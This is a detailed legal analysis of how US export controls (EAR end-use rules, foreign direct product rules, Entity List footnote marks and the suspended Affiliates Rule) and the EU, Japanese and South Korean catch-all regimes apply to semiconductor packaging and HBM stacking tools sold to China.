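When the packaging line is inside an advanced wafer factory, the building meets the test because of the work on the wafers, but the supplier must still ask what its own tool will do there. A moulding press seals chips without changing their technology level, so the factory is not using it for "production" and the supplier needs no licence under (a)(2)(i). The supplier of test machines had complained about this kind of control by location, and BIS agreed with that supplier. A packaging tool in an advanced factory can still need a licence if it changes the technology level, also works on unfinished wafers, or is used for development.

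The same reasoning applies to a packaging hall connected to an advanced wafer factory by an enclosed bridge. The bridge may make the hall part of an advanced facility, but it does not change what a moulding press inside does. The connection matters more for a grinder or a bonder, because the exclusion may not cover what those machines do.

### What "technology level" could mean

The October 2023 rule defines "technology node" by reference to an industry roadmap and "advanced-node integrated circuit" by a list of criteria. It uses "technology level" without defining it, and the phrase has at least three possible meanings.

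"Technology level" could mean the process node, which roughly describes how finely the factory prints its circuits. BIS seems to have used the phrase this way in another answer. When a commenter asked it to limit the control on toolmakers to advanced-node capabilities, BIS responded that it had narrowed the control in other ways "but not by technology level". Under this reading, ordinary packaging never changes the level, because stacking and sealing chips does not make their transistors or memory cells smaller.

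The phrase could instead refer to the characteristics that make a chip advanced under section 772.1. The supplier of test machines had framed its request this way, and BIS accepted it. In 2023 the choice between the two meanings made little practical difference, because ordinary packaging did not change any characteristic covered by the criteria then in force. The choice mattered more once BIS added criteria for DRAM that depend on vias and stacking.

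Little in the text supports a broader reading in which "technology level" means performance, so that any package that makes a processor faster raises it. That reading would count most advanced packaging as production, including Huawei's plan to bond several layers of logic together, because almost any advanced package improves performance in some way. The exclusion would then cover little beyond testing and the simplest kinds of assembly. The EAR also has separate performance thresholds for finished AI chips, so BIS could have used similar language here if it had wanted to.

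### How vias and stacking affect the DRAM test

A DRAM chip is advanced if it meets any one of the criteria for cell area, memory density or vias. In January 2025, BIS added the via criterion, which is more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die (a single bare chip). BIS explained that its earlier figures were based on a theoretical model of an 18-nanometre process and did not fully match what memory makers produced. As a result, the controls had not covered HBM and some other advanced DRAM.

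If "technology level" follows the section 772.1 criteria, forming vias can change it. For example, adding 4,000 vias to a DRAM die from an older process that meets none of the criteria would make it an advanced-node integrated circuit, even though its memory cells are unchanged. A wafer factory normally forms the vias before finishing the wafer, so the step is probably not back-end anyway. Some manufacturers, however, form vias later, from the back of a wafer they have already thinned. A packaging house can do this work, and under this argument the exclusion would not cover it.

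Thinning is harder to classify. On a literal reading, the die has no *through*-silicon vias until the grinder and the reveal etcher expose the far ends of the copper, so the grinder helps create the feature that makes the die advanced. On a more practical reading, the factory has made the vias once the copper is in place. BIS's explanation of the criterion does not address when a via begins to count.

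A bonder can turn ordinary dies into an advanced product, because stacking them can push the product over the density limit, which BIS measures across the whole stack. BIS counts vias per die, so stacking cannot push a product over the via limit. A stack of three dies with 2,000 vias each still has only 2,000 per die.

If each die already has more than 3,000 vias, as BIS seems to expect of dies made for HBM, the wafer factory has produced advanced DRAM before the packaging house receives it. Bonding still raises the density but does not move the product into a different legal category. The packaging house can argue that bonding did not alter the technology level, which was already advanced. The opposing argument is that a rise in density is an alteration, whichever side of the limit the product starts on.

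The via criterion therefore strengthens the control on the DRAM factory, where any item used for production will need a licence. But, somewhat perversely, it gives a packaging house that stacks purpose-made HBM dies a better defence than it gives one that stacks older dies with few vias.

### The case for each reading

The narrow reading of the control takes "technology level" to mean the process node, which leaves all ordinary packaging outside (a)(2), including HBM stacking. Supporters can point to the wording of the exclusion, which gives assembly and packaging as examples, and a thermocompression bonder assembles chips. BIS wrote the exclusion in 2023, when no DRAM criterion depended on stacking, so it probably did not choose "technology level" with stacks in mind.

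The later amendments also give this reading some support. When the Bureau of Industry and Security brought the makers of packaging equipment under (a)(4) in December 2024, it left the packaging exclusion in (a)(2) unchanged. It could have amended (a)(5) in the same rule if it had wanted to control tools for stacking HBM in packaging houses. It also said that it did not intend the new DRAM definition to change the current impact of the controls, and treating packaging houses as advanced factories would change that impact considerably.

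On the wide reading, "technology level" means the criteria in section 772.1, so the exclusion does not cover a step that changes how a chip measures against them. The best argument for this reading is that the narrow one makes part of the exclusion almost redundant. BIS excluded only packaging that does not alter the technology level, and it invited exporters to ask whether "a back-end activity alters the technology level". If the answer were always no, the condition and the invitation would both be pointless, so BIS seems to have expected some back-end work to remain under control.

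HBM is the obvious candidate for treating packaging as production. Without its vias and stacking it would be ordinary DRAM, and those features allow it to supply data fast enough for an AI processor. It was also the workaround that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) especially wanted to prevent when it replaced the half-pitch test. Excluding the machine that builds the stack would leave part of that workaround open. BIS later recognised a similar problem with finished processors, warning that a packaging company could turn chips below a control threshold into a product above it.

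The wide reading is more persuasive where stacking pushes a product over the density limit, because packaging then makes the product advanced. It is weaker for dies that were already advanced before packaging. It also depends on BIS having changed the reach of an old exclusion by amending a definition elsewhere in the EAR. An amendment can have that effect, but BIS discussed HBM when explaining the two DRAM amendments and did not mention (a)(5), which is surprising if it intended such a change.

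Under the wide reading, stacking HBM would count as production. The building where it happens would become an advanced facility, and a supplier of unlisted items for the stacking line would need a licence. The exclusion would still cover steps that do not change the technology level, so a packaging house could keep buying moulding resin and final test equipment without a licence under (a)(2), provided it did not use them for development.

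### Packaging research

The exclusion changes the meaning of "production" but not of "development", which also appears in (a)(2). The EAR uses "development" for the stages before serial production, including pilot production and the assembly and testing of prototypes. Packaging research at an advanced chip factory can therefore fall within the rule even if routine packaging there does not.

BIS explained in 2023 that it wanted to cover development and product engineering in research factories that may not manufacture in volume. The rule does not cover a building where only development takes place, because BIS did not want to catch companies that just design consumer products such as smartphone chips.

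On the narrow reading, the same machine can need a licence for one use but not another. Suppose an advanced memory factory orders an unlisted American bonder. The supplier needs a licence if the factory will use the bonder to develop a new way of stacking chips, but not if it will use it for routine stacking. If the factory later moves the bonder from routine work to research, that change of end use could need a licence as an in-country transfer. Engineers often adjust a process on the machines that will run it, so it may be hard to tell when development ends and routine use begins.

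A supplier might argue that research into a package is not development of an integrated circuit. That argument is hard to make if packaging is a stage of producing a circuit, as BIS has written in the context of foreign-made machines. It would be simpler for a Chinese memory company to put its bonding laboratory in a separate building that produces no chips. On BIS's explanation, the laboratory would be outside (a)(2), and an American supplier could sell it an unlisted bonder without a licence under that paragraph. The company could then apply what it learned there to other machines in its factory.

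### Rules that the exclusion does not change

Paragraph (a)(5) applies only "for purposes of paragraph (a)(2)", so it does not help a company that supplies a Chinese maker of packaging equipment under (a)(4). BIS accepted in 2023 that the same principle should apply to (a)(4), but it removed the corresponding limit a year later. The exclusion also does not affect licence requirements under the control list. For example, a fast via etcher in entry 3B001 needs a licence for China even if the buyer will use it for packaging that leaves the technology level unchanged.

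The limit to (a)(2) may matter most for foreign-made tools. In January 2025 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for footnote 5 companies to other Chinese facilities that produce advanced logic or DRAM. That rule is in section 734.9, where (a)(5) does not apply, so the general definition of production presumably applies instead. A packaging house that stacks HBM might then count as an advanced facility when it buys a foreign-made bonder but not when it buys an American one. BIS probably did not intend that result. The wide reading of (a)(5) would resolve the inconsistency for HBM, but not for ordinary packaging of advanced logic chips.

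Paragraph (d)(3) of section 744.6 does exclude the same back-end steps from "production", in almost the same words. The section restricts what "US persons", who include American citizens and companies, may do to support certain activities abroad, even when the equipment involved is outside US export jurisdiction. Under the text BIS adopted in October 2023, US persons need a licence to ship, install or service such equipment if they know that an advanced chip factory in China will use it to develop or produce chips.

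Suppose an American engineer works for a Chinese service company and installs a Dutch bonder that is not subject to the EAR. If the bonder will do routine packaging that leaves the technology level unchanged, the engineer does not need a licence under the provision on chip factories. The engineer may need one if the factory will use the bonder for packaging research, because (d)(3), like (a)(5), leaves the controls on "development" in place. The exclusion also does not apply to a neighbouring provision on equipment that matches some of the strictest entries on the control list.

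The two sections differ in which factories they cover. The provision on US persons applies to facilities of companies headquartered in China or Macau. It therefore does not cover an American who services a foreign-made tool at a South Korean company's memory factory in China, although a US supplier may need a licence to sell a tool to that factory.

### Five tools

The table applies (a)(2)(i) to five machines that a supplier wants to sell to buyers in China. Each machine is subject to the EAR, none of the buyers is on the Entity List, and the supplier knows what each buyer will do. The machines are for routine manufacturing, not for development. "Caught" means that the supplier needs a licence under (a)(2)(i), regardless of what the control list requires.

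| Tool and its work | If technology level means process node | If it means the section 772.1 criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via etcher in a factory making DRAM dies with more than 3,000 vias | Caught | Caught | **Caught** |
| Wafer grinder in the same building, thinning those dies | Not caught | Arguably caught | **Unclear** |
| Thermocompression bonder in a separate packaging house, stacking HBM | Not caught | Arguably caught | **Unclear** |
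| Hybrid bonder in a separate packaging house, joining finished logic dies | Not caught | Not caught | **Not caught** |
| Lithography tool in a separate plant that makes only passive interposers | Not caught | Not caught | **Not caught** |

The via etcher is the clearest case because it works on a wafer that is not yet complete. A BIS note in the 2023 version of (a)(4) described front-end equipment as equipment used from the blank wafer to the completed wafer, with the circuits still on it. The note applied to a different paragraph and BIS has since removed it, but it is still a useful guide to where BIS thought the front end stopped. The etcher is therefore outside the exclusion on either meaning of technology level. The factory is advanced because its dies exceed the via limit, even if it uses an old process. If the dies had only 1,000 vias and met none of the other criteria, the factory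 would not be advanced and the etcher would not be caught.

The grinder is used after the circuits are finished, which suggests a back-end step. But grinding also lets the vias pass through the silicon, and a supplier cannot be sure that BIS would consider the technology level unchanged. The case for the exclusion is much stronger for ordinary DRAM without vias, since the grinder only makes those chips thinner. If the factory uses one grinder for both products, the supplier has to judge the machine by its work on the dies with vias.

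The supplier of the thermocompression bonder should find out whether the unstacked dies are already advanced. If they are not, but the stack exceeds the density limit, there is a strong argument that the bonder needs a licence. If the dies already exceed the via limit, the packaging house can argue that the bonder does not change their level. Neither argument is certain enough to rely on for an expensive machine, so an advisory opinion would be worth the delay.

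The controls do not catch the hybrid bonder for logic because the logic criteria concern transistor architecture and process node, and bonding finished dies changes neither. In a factory that bonds two wafers partway through manufacturing and then continues to build circuits on them, bonding would be a front-end step, and the supplier would need a licence if the factory made advanced chips. Some NAND makers already build memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and bond the two together, so a hybrid bonder is not always a back-end tool.

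A passive interposer contains wiring and vias but no transistors, so it is probably not an integrated circuit, and it cannot meet the logic criteria. The via limit is irrelevant because it applies only to DRAM. A plant that makes only passive interposers is therefore not an advanced facility.

The answer becomes unclear if the interposer line is inside an advanced logic factory. BIS could argue that the lithography tool helps produce the finished multi-chip circuit and that printing wiring on a blank wafer is not a back-end step. The supplier could answer that an interposer is part of the package. The factory might also be able to use the tool to print some of the coarser layers of an advanced chip. If it had bought the tool only for interposers, this would change the end use and could require a licence for an in-country transfer.

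## Foreign-made tools and named buyers

The examples so far mostly involved American tools, but many packaging tools come from elsewhere. Large bonder makers include Besi in the Netherlands, Hanmi in South Korea and ASMPT in Singapore, and the Japanese company Disco leads the market for wafer grinders. The end-use rule in section 744.23 covers only items subject to the EAR. Even if BIS knows exactly how a Chinese factory will use a Dutch bonder, it has no power over the sale unless the machine meets one of the jurisdiction tests in part 734 of the EAR. BIS has widened those tests for certain buyers by marking their names on the Entity List with footnote 5.

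### Origin and US content

If a bonder is built in the Netherlands and flown directly to China, neither its location nor its origin makes it subject to the EAR. But if its maker first shows it to customers at a laboratory in Arizona, sending it on to China is an export from the United States.

The next test is whether controlled US content exceeds the usual 25 percent threshold for China. Lawyers call a smaller share *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a licence to go to China by itself because of what it is, so the end-use rules and the Entity List do not affect the calculation.

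Suppose a Dutch bonder sells for €2 million and contains €700,000 of American parts and software. These make up 35 percent of the price, but if only one of them, worth €100,000, would need a licence for China, the controlled share is 5 percent. Many of the cameras, motors and control programs in a packaging tool are probably unlisted or lightly controlled, so the ordinary test will seldom bring such a tool under US jurisdiction.

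In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the US-content threshold for two groups of chipmaking tools. A tool in either group can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations if it contains a single US-origin chip from the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the control list. BIS had covered tools containing foreign chips through two new foreign direct product rules, and it wanted tools containing American chips to face the same control.

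### What counts as a direct product

A direct product is the immediate result of using a particular technology or piece of software. The EAR contained eleven types of foreign direct product rule in October 2026, according to the Japanese company Timewell (2026). Each combines a test of the product with a test of its destination, recipient or intended use.

BIS wrote two of these rules for chipmaking tools in December 2024, after finding that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign equipment that depended on US technology. The "equipment rule" covers certain tightly controlled machines going to China, whoever the buyer is. The "footnote 5 rule" covers a much wider range of machines, but mainly for buyers marked with footnote 5.

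A foreign-made tool can meet the product test of either rule through the technology used to make it or through the plant that made it. It can also qualify through a "major component" of the plant, the Bureau of Industry and Security's term for equipment essential to production, including test equipment. The December 2024 rules also cover a tool that merely contains something from a qualifying plant.

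The condition on contents is the easiest to meet, usually because the tool contains a chip. An American company designs a deposition machine, a Taiwanese factory uses that machine to make a motor-control chip, and a Dutch company installs the chip in a bonder. The bonder meets the product test even if the Dutch company used no American technology in its own work. Testing counts as part of making the chip, so using one suitable American tester at the end of the production line is enough to meet the condition.

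BIS concluded from supply-chain data that US tools are so common in chip factories that it can presume every chip was made with at least one of them. It therefore added a red flag for foreign tools that match a listed entry and contain at least one chip. The exporter must resolve the red flag before shipping. For a modern bonder, this would mean tracing how other companies made each of its many chips, which few toolmakers could do. In practice, the product test therefore depends mostly on whether the machine matches a listed entry.

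### The equipment rule

The equipment rule covers the most restricted parts of entry 3B001 and the inspection equipment for EUV masks in 3B002. It covers only two machines from the packaging sequence, the via etcher and the reveal etcher, and excludes bonders, grinders and dicing saws.

An etcher meets the technology test only if it is the direct product of software or technology in entry 3D992 or 3E992, which BIS created for the same group of machines. The plant and contents tests use a longer list of entries, including those for the technology behind lightly controlled tools.

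The destination test requires the exporter to know that the machine is going to Macau or a country in Group D:5, which includes China. BIS also removed the de minimis threshold for these machines, so one US-origin chip is enough to bring a machine under US jurisdiction.

BIS then exempts exporters from the licence requirement if they are in a country named in supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the EAR, or in a country with equivalent controls on the machine. Neither exemption is open to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company cannot qualify by shipping through a Dutch subsidiary.

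The exempted countries in Supplement no. 4 include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and many other European countries, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A South Korean via etcher that meets the 3B001 thresholds therefore needs a US licence for China unless South Korea has an equivalent control, while the same machine from Japan does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the exempted governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal authority to control the most important equipment themselves. However, a listed country keeps its exemption even if it does not restrict the machine.

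### The footnote 5 rule

The footnote 5 rule is the relevant one for most packaging tools. It covers much of the rest of 3B001 and 3B002, certain scanning electron microscopes, the intermediate entries 3B993 and 3B994, and the lightly controlled entries 3B991 and 3B992, apart from some masks and mask materials. A foreign tool that matches none of these entries is outside the rule, whoever buys it.

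For a 3B991 tool, the technology test covers software and technology in 3D991 and 3E991 related to that kind of equipment. A program written specifically for developing bonders could qualify if bonders belong in 3B991, but a general engineering program that a Dutch company uses to draw machine parts probably would not. The plant and contents tests work as they do under the equipment rule.

A transaction meets the buyer test if the exporter knows that a footnote 5 company is a party to it, or that the tool will become part of something such a company produces, purchases or orders. Since January 2025, the test has also covered other Chinese facilities that produce advanced logic or DRAM, so footnote 5 status is no longer required.

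The matching de minimis provision applies when a tool in these entries contains a US-origin chip and is going to a footnote 5 company. It does not apply to an unlisted tool, which remains subject to the ordinary 25 percent test.

### Whether a bonder is in 3B991

Whether the footnote 5 rule can apply to a foreign-made bonder depends on the bonder's classification. The first section left that classification open for hybrid bonders, but the text of the control list allows a fuller answer for each kind of assembly tool.

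The entry in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, current to August 2026, is narrower than its heading, which sounds broad enough for any machine that makes electronic parts. The paragraph on equipment for making integrated circuits introduces its contents with "as follows", so a tool has to match one of the descriptions underneath. For assembly, these are certain die bonders, machines that make multiple bonds in a single operation, and machines that seal heated caps onto ceramic packages. A note excludes general-purpose spot welders.

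The list does not name wire bonders, which connect a chip to its package with fine wires. They make one bond at a time, so they do not fit the description of multiple bonds in a single operation and are probably EAR99.

The scope of the control list's paragraph on die bonders depends on the term "hybrid integrated circuit". The EAR defines the term more broadly than older usage did, as any combination of chips that perform a specific function together, if at least one device is not encapsulated, the maker joined them by normal chipmaking methods, and users would replace the unit whole and would not normally take it apart. Read literally, this could include an HBM stack. But the control list elsewhere treats three-dimensional integrated circuits, whose layers are joined by vertical connections, as a separate type of chip, and an HBM stack fits that type better. A bonder built for HBM is therefore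 not clearly "specially designed" for hybrid integrated circuits, even if it easily meets the thresholds for accuracy and travel.

The paragraph on multiple bonds fits thermocompression bonders better. One of its examples is the tape bonder, an older machine that can press a heated tool onto many metal leads, joining them all at once. A thermocompression bonder does much the same with thousands of solder bumps. It is far more precise than the machines the drafters had in mind, but the wording describes it well, so the best reading is that it belongs in 3B991.

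A hybrid bonder is harder to classify because the copper contacts usually fuse in a separate furnace after the chip leaves the machine. If "bonds" means electrical joints, the bonder does not produce them. If the word also covers the initial adhesion of the insulating material, it is still unclear whether two faces sticking together make one bond or thousands. A seller can reasonably classify a stand-alone hybrid bonder as EAR99. The same argument applies to a flip-chip bonder that only places chips, with the solder melted later in an oven.

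A hybrid bonder that might be unlisted if sold separately may be covered by a list entry when it is part of an integrated system. Some suppliers combine hybrid bonding with cleaning, surface treatment and inspection in one installation. The paragraphs on chipmaking equipment in 3B991 and 3B992 also cover "systems incorporating" the equipment they describe. Entry 3B992 describes optical inspection tools that automatically find defects of 0.6 micrometres or smaller on processed wafers by comparing patterns. If a bonding system includes such a tool, the whole system may fall under 3B992.

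| Assembly or finishing tool | Closest wording on the list | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wire bonder | None; it makes one bond at a time | EAR99 |
| Precise die bonder made for hybrid integrated circuits | The die-bonder paragraph | 3B991 |
| Thermocompression bonder | Multiple bonds in a single operation | 3B991 |
| Flip-chip bonder that leaves soldering to an oven | The same, but the joints form elsewhere | Unclear; EAR99 is defensible |
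| Stand-alone hybrid bonder | The same, but the copper fuses elsewhere | Unclear; EAR99 is defensible |
| Hybrid bonding system with a qualifying inspection tool | Systems incorporating listed equipment | Probably 3B992 |
| Single-sided wafer polisher | A note excludes it from the wafer-finishing paragraph | Probably EAR99 |

An exporter can ask BIS for an official classification, which would be sensible for a new bonder. Without a classification, the footnote 5 rule probably covers the established technology for stacking HBM but may miss the newer technology that allows denser stacks. The exclusion for single-sided polishers widens the gap, because hybrid bonding depends on very flat surfaces.

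### Where the seller ships from

The sale of a 3B991 bonder might not need a licence even when the footnote 5 rule makes the bonder subject to the EAR. The licence requirement in section 744.11(a)(2)(v) depends on which country the machine is shipped from and where the company shipping it is based.

For shipments from countries in Group A:5, which includes Japan, South Korea and most of Western Europe, the requirement covers only certain sales of tools in 3B993. That entry includes wafer-factory equipment such as advanced etchers and annealing machines, but not bonders. For shipments from other countries, the requirement also covers 3B991, unless the seller or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a country named in supplement no. 4. The table shows how these conditions apply to a thermocompression bonder in 3B991 that is subject to the EAR only through the footnote 5 rule or its matching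 de minimis provision.

| Shipment to a footnote 5 company in China | Home of the seller and its parent | US licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| From the Netherlands | Netherlands | No |
| From South Korea | South Korea | No |
| From Malaysia | Netherlands | No |
| From Singapore | Singapore | Yes |
| Resale within China | China | Yes |
| Transfer within China | Netherlands | No |

South Korea is not on the list in supplement no. 4, so its via etchers do not get the automatic exemption from the equipment rule. But it is in Group A:5, so its lightly controlled bonders do not need a licence under the footnote 5 rule. On this reading, Besi and Hanmi can sell 3B991 bonders to a marked company without a US licence, but a Singaporean competitor shipping from home needs one.

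The Singaporean company can use that difference in its license application. The case-by-case review for tools with foreign equivalents applies here too, unless the buyer's Entity List entry sets another policy. The company could therefore point to the Dutch or South Korean bonder. If its machine is an EAR99 hybrid bonder, it may not need to apply, because neither the footnote 5 rule nor the matching de minimis provision covers unlisted tools.

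The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the new control on high-bandwidth memory, the eight new red flags and both foreign direct product rules would together add only about 75 licence applications a year. For packaging tools, the exemptions leave most of the decision to the exporting country's government.

### Naming the buyer instead of proving the use

For tools subject to the EAR, the Entity List is much simpler than the end-use rule. If the buyer's listing covers all items subject to the EAR, the supplier of an American bonder needs a licence whatever the buyer's factory makes and whether or not bonding counts as production. The supplier also needs a licence for moulding resin, because the back-end exclusion does not apply to the Entity List's licence requirements.

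The government investigates buyers in advance, so nobody has to show that a particular bonder will stack memory for an AI processor. A committee of US agencies may list a company if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the first companies marked with footnote 5 as supporting, or potentially supporting, China's production of advanced chips.

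This makes the rule easier to follow but less precise. A listed company can lose access to tools for making camera sensors as well as tools for making AI chips. A company that BIS has not identified can buy the same tools unless the end-use rule or another control applies.

Paragraph (a)(2)(iv) of section 744.23 excludes footnote 5 companies from the two provisions on supplying chip factories, on the ground that the Entity List already requires a licence for those sales. The Entity List does require a licence to sell these companies an American bonder.

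The footnote 5 rule can make a foreign-made tool, such as a Dutch thermocompression bonder, subject to the EAR even when the exemptions remove the licence requirement. Without paragraph (a)(2)(iv), the end-use rule could still require a licence if the buyer ran an advanced chip factory and wanted the bonder for work that counts as production, because that rule covers any item subject to the EAR. Paragraph (a)(2)(iv) therefore also protects the exemptions for foreign sellers.

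### Which companies carry the mark

BIS gave the mark to companies it connected with advanced chip production, so it applies mainly to chip factories. Several plants owned by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, carry it. Many of the toolmakers that BIS added to the Entity List in December 2024 are there instead for their role in building up China's own equipment industry.

The footnote 5 mark does not reliably show which companies stack memory in China. In December 2024, BIS did not list CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, or the three largest packaging houses, JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian. SJ Semiconductor, a packaging specialist that began as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, has been on the Entity List since 2020, but that listing predates footnote 5. BIS can add companies or marks at any time, so an exporter has to check the current list for each sale.

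The end-use rule still covers American tools that an unmarked memory company such as CXMT would use for advanced production. The January 2025 extension of the footnote 5 rule matters for foreign tools. An unmarked packaging company may fall outside both rules, particularly if its work does not count as production.

### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

A company on the Entity List can also buy through a subsidiary. Traditionally, a listing did not automatically cover a legally separate company, even a wholly owned one. BIS changed this on September 29, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect immediately (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). The rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by companies on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users. It also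 covered companies owned by certain parties under US sanctions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) counted both direct and indirect ownership and added up the shares of different listed owners. If a listed chipmaker owned 35 percent of a packaging house and a listed toolmaker owned 15 percent, the packaging house reached the 50 percent threshold. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* explains that the calculation then starts again at the next level. If that packaging house owned half of a testing company, the rule also covered the testing company, even though the chipmaker and toolmaker together indirectly owned only 25 percent of it.

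The rule covered ownership but not control by other means, such as the right to appoint directors. It also did not extend restrictions from a listed subsidiary to an unlisted parent. A smaller stake was a red flag, and an exporter that knew of listed owners but could not establish their share had to get a licence before going ahead.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. After trade talks between the United States and China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025. Days before the rule was due to return in November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing work on a broader agreement with China.

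As of December 2026, majority ownership by a listed company does not by itself create a licence requirement. An exporter still cannot knowingly use a subsidiary as a front for its listed parent, and BIS advises extra checks on sales to affiliates. Two of the December 2024 red flags also help exporters identify companies that take over a listed company's business. One is a new customer whose senior managers or engineers overlap with those of a listed company. The other is a new customer that asks for a tool designed for a former customer now on the list.

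The suspended amendments include changes to part 734, which contains the foreign direct product rules. If BIS lets the amendments take effect again, the footnote 5 designation would probably extend to majority-owned affiliates, and foreign toolmakers would have to check the ownership of many more Chinese packaging companies.

### One European bonder, two buyers

Suppose a Dutch company makes a thermocompression bonder in the Netherlands. Its engineers developed the machine with American software that is designed for this purpose and falls under entry 3D991. The control board contains a chip made in Taiwan, and the machine has no US-origin chips. A Chinese chipmaker with the footnote 5 mark orders one of the bonders.

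The bonder is not of US origin and has never been in the United States. The American software installed on it would need no licence for China, so it does not count towards the 25 percent threshold. The special de minimis provision does not apply, because no chip in the machine is of US origin.

The footnote 5 rule applies. A thermocompression bonder belongs in 3B991 on the best reading, and this one is arguably the direct product of the American design program. Even without that program, the Taiwanese chip would raise a red flag that the Dutch company could hardly resolve. The buyer has a footnote 5 designation and is a party to the sale, so the bonder is subject to the EAR. But the sale needs no US licence, because the bonder is in 3B991 and ships from the Netherlands.

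A year later the chipmaker wants to pass the bonder to the unlisted packaging house that stacks its chips. This changes the end user within China, and a marked company is a party to the transaction. The chipmaker is Chinese, so the exemption for Dutch sellers does not cover it. As BIS explained the rule, the transfer needs a US licence even though the original sale did not.

The packaging house could instead order a new bonder directly from the Dutch company. If the marked chipmaker is not a party to that order, the sale does not meet the ordinary buyer test. The bonder will work on the chipmaker's products but will not become part of them. The result could change if the chipmaker pays for the bonder and keeps it at the packaging house, as chip companies sometimes do with specialised equipment, because the chipmaker would then be the purchaser. Even then, the Dutch company's exemption applies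 if the bonder ships from the Netherlands.

The January 2025 extension could also make the new bonder subject to the EAR, if stacking HBM makes the packaging house an advanced DRAM facility under the general definition of production. The exemption for shipments from the Netherlands would presumably apply there too. A Singaporean supplier would have more reason to ask BIS for advice. If the chipmaker owned half of the packaging house, the Affiliates Rule would not change the result until at least January 2027, but the supplier would have good reason to ask who will really use the machine.

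The direct sale would be riskier if the packaging house's customer were Huawei. Huawei carries footnote 1, an older mark with a different foreign direct product rule, and several Chinese developers of AI chips and supercomputers carry footnote 4. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*, the footnote 4 rule covers any kind of foreign-made item and also applies when the item will be used to produce something for a marked company. The footnote 1 rule has similar wording on production. A chip inside the bonder would not by itself trigger either rule, but the American design program could, because 3D991 is one of the entries both rules cover.

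The Dutch company could therefore need a US licence to sell the bonder to an unlisted packaging house if it knew that the machine would stack chips ordered by Huawei. Classifying the bonder as EAR99 would not necessarily help, since these older rules are not limited to listed tools. Timewell notes that the footnote 1 and footnote 4 rules have no exception for shipments from Japan, and the exemptions that protect Dutch sellers under the December 2024 rules do not apply to the footnote rules.

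## Other countries' catch-all powers and the US bill to align them

Because of the exemptions in the footnote 5 rule, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea mostly decide for themselves whether their companies may sell packaging tools to China. If a Chinese memory company orders a hybrid bonder that no control list describes, and the seller knows the machine will stack HBM for AI processors, that knowledge could be enough to require a US licence under section 744.23. It usually isn't enough under the catch-all laws of the main foreign suppliers, because those laws are about weapons.

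### The European Union and the Netherlands

The EU controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. Annex I is its control list, and Article 4 is the catch-all for goods outside the annex. Article 4 has three triggers:

- use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
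- use as parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without permission.

An exporter needs an authorisation if its national authority tells it that the buyer intends, or may intend, the item for one of these uses. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require an authorisation. Member states may extend the requirement to exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

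Production equipment such as a bonder has a military end use if it is used to develop, make or maintain goods on a national military list. A chip designed specially for a military radar could be on such a list, but an AI processor on general sale is not, even if an army later buys thousands of them. A factory that stacks memory for that processor is therefore not making military goods.

It is also unclear whether the military trigger applies to China. The regulation covers embargoes based on a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. The EU's arms embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration by European leaders, which does not fit that definition well. National authorities may read it differently.

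Article 9 is more promising because it allows a member state to restrict unlisted dual-use goods for reasons of public security or human rights, without showing a military use. The Dutch government used it in 2023 to require licences for certain lithography and deposition machines, and later extended the measure to more equipment. The government could add hybrid bonders in the same way, but that would be an item control, so it would apply to makers of camera sensors as well as makers of AI memory. Article 9 does not clearly prevent a government from basing a measure on end use instead, for instance by covering any tool for an advanced chip factory, but the Dutch measure does not do this.

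Article 10 allows one member state to use another's control list. If the Netherlands listed hybrid bonders under Article 9, the Austrian authorities could require EV Group, an Austrian maker of bonding equipment, to obtain an authorisation for a particular sale by informing it that the sale raised a public security concern. This works only if the other state has a published control list, so a Dutch measure that depended on the buyer's purpose might be harder for Austria to use than a plain list of machines.

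### Japan

Japan's catch-all rules cover almost all goods except food and timber. One set, on weapons of mass destruction, applies when the exporter learns of such a use, when the buyer has a history of such work, or when METI, the economy ministry, sends a notice.

The other set concerns conventional weapons, and Japan tightened it on October 9, 2025. Before then, a company shipping unlisted goods to China needed a licence under these rules only if METI notified it. Exporters now have to check the end use and end user themselves when they ship certain sensitive goods to China and most other countries. Other unlisted goods still need a licence only if METI notifies the exporter. METI can now also send notices about shipments to trusted countries, which were previously exempt from the catch-all, if it suspects that the goods will be re-exported.

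The seller of an unlisted grinder must therefore check whether the machine is among the specified goods. If it is, the seller must look for signs that the buyer will use it to develop, make or use weapons. A plan to thin wafers for HBM is not such a sign. The reform required exporters to make more checks, but it did not add making advanced chips to the purposes they check for.

### South Korea and Singapore

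South Korea calls its catch-all a situational licence. Under its Foreign Trade Act, an exporter of unlisted goods needs one if it knows that the buyer intends to divert them to weapons of mass destruction, missiles or conventional weapons. It also needs one if it suspects this from warning signs described in the law, such as a buyer's refusal to explain the final use. The rules are lighter for a group of trusted destinations that does not include China. Because the test is diversion to weapons, Hanmi could know exactly which AI processor its bonder will serve and still not need a situational licence.

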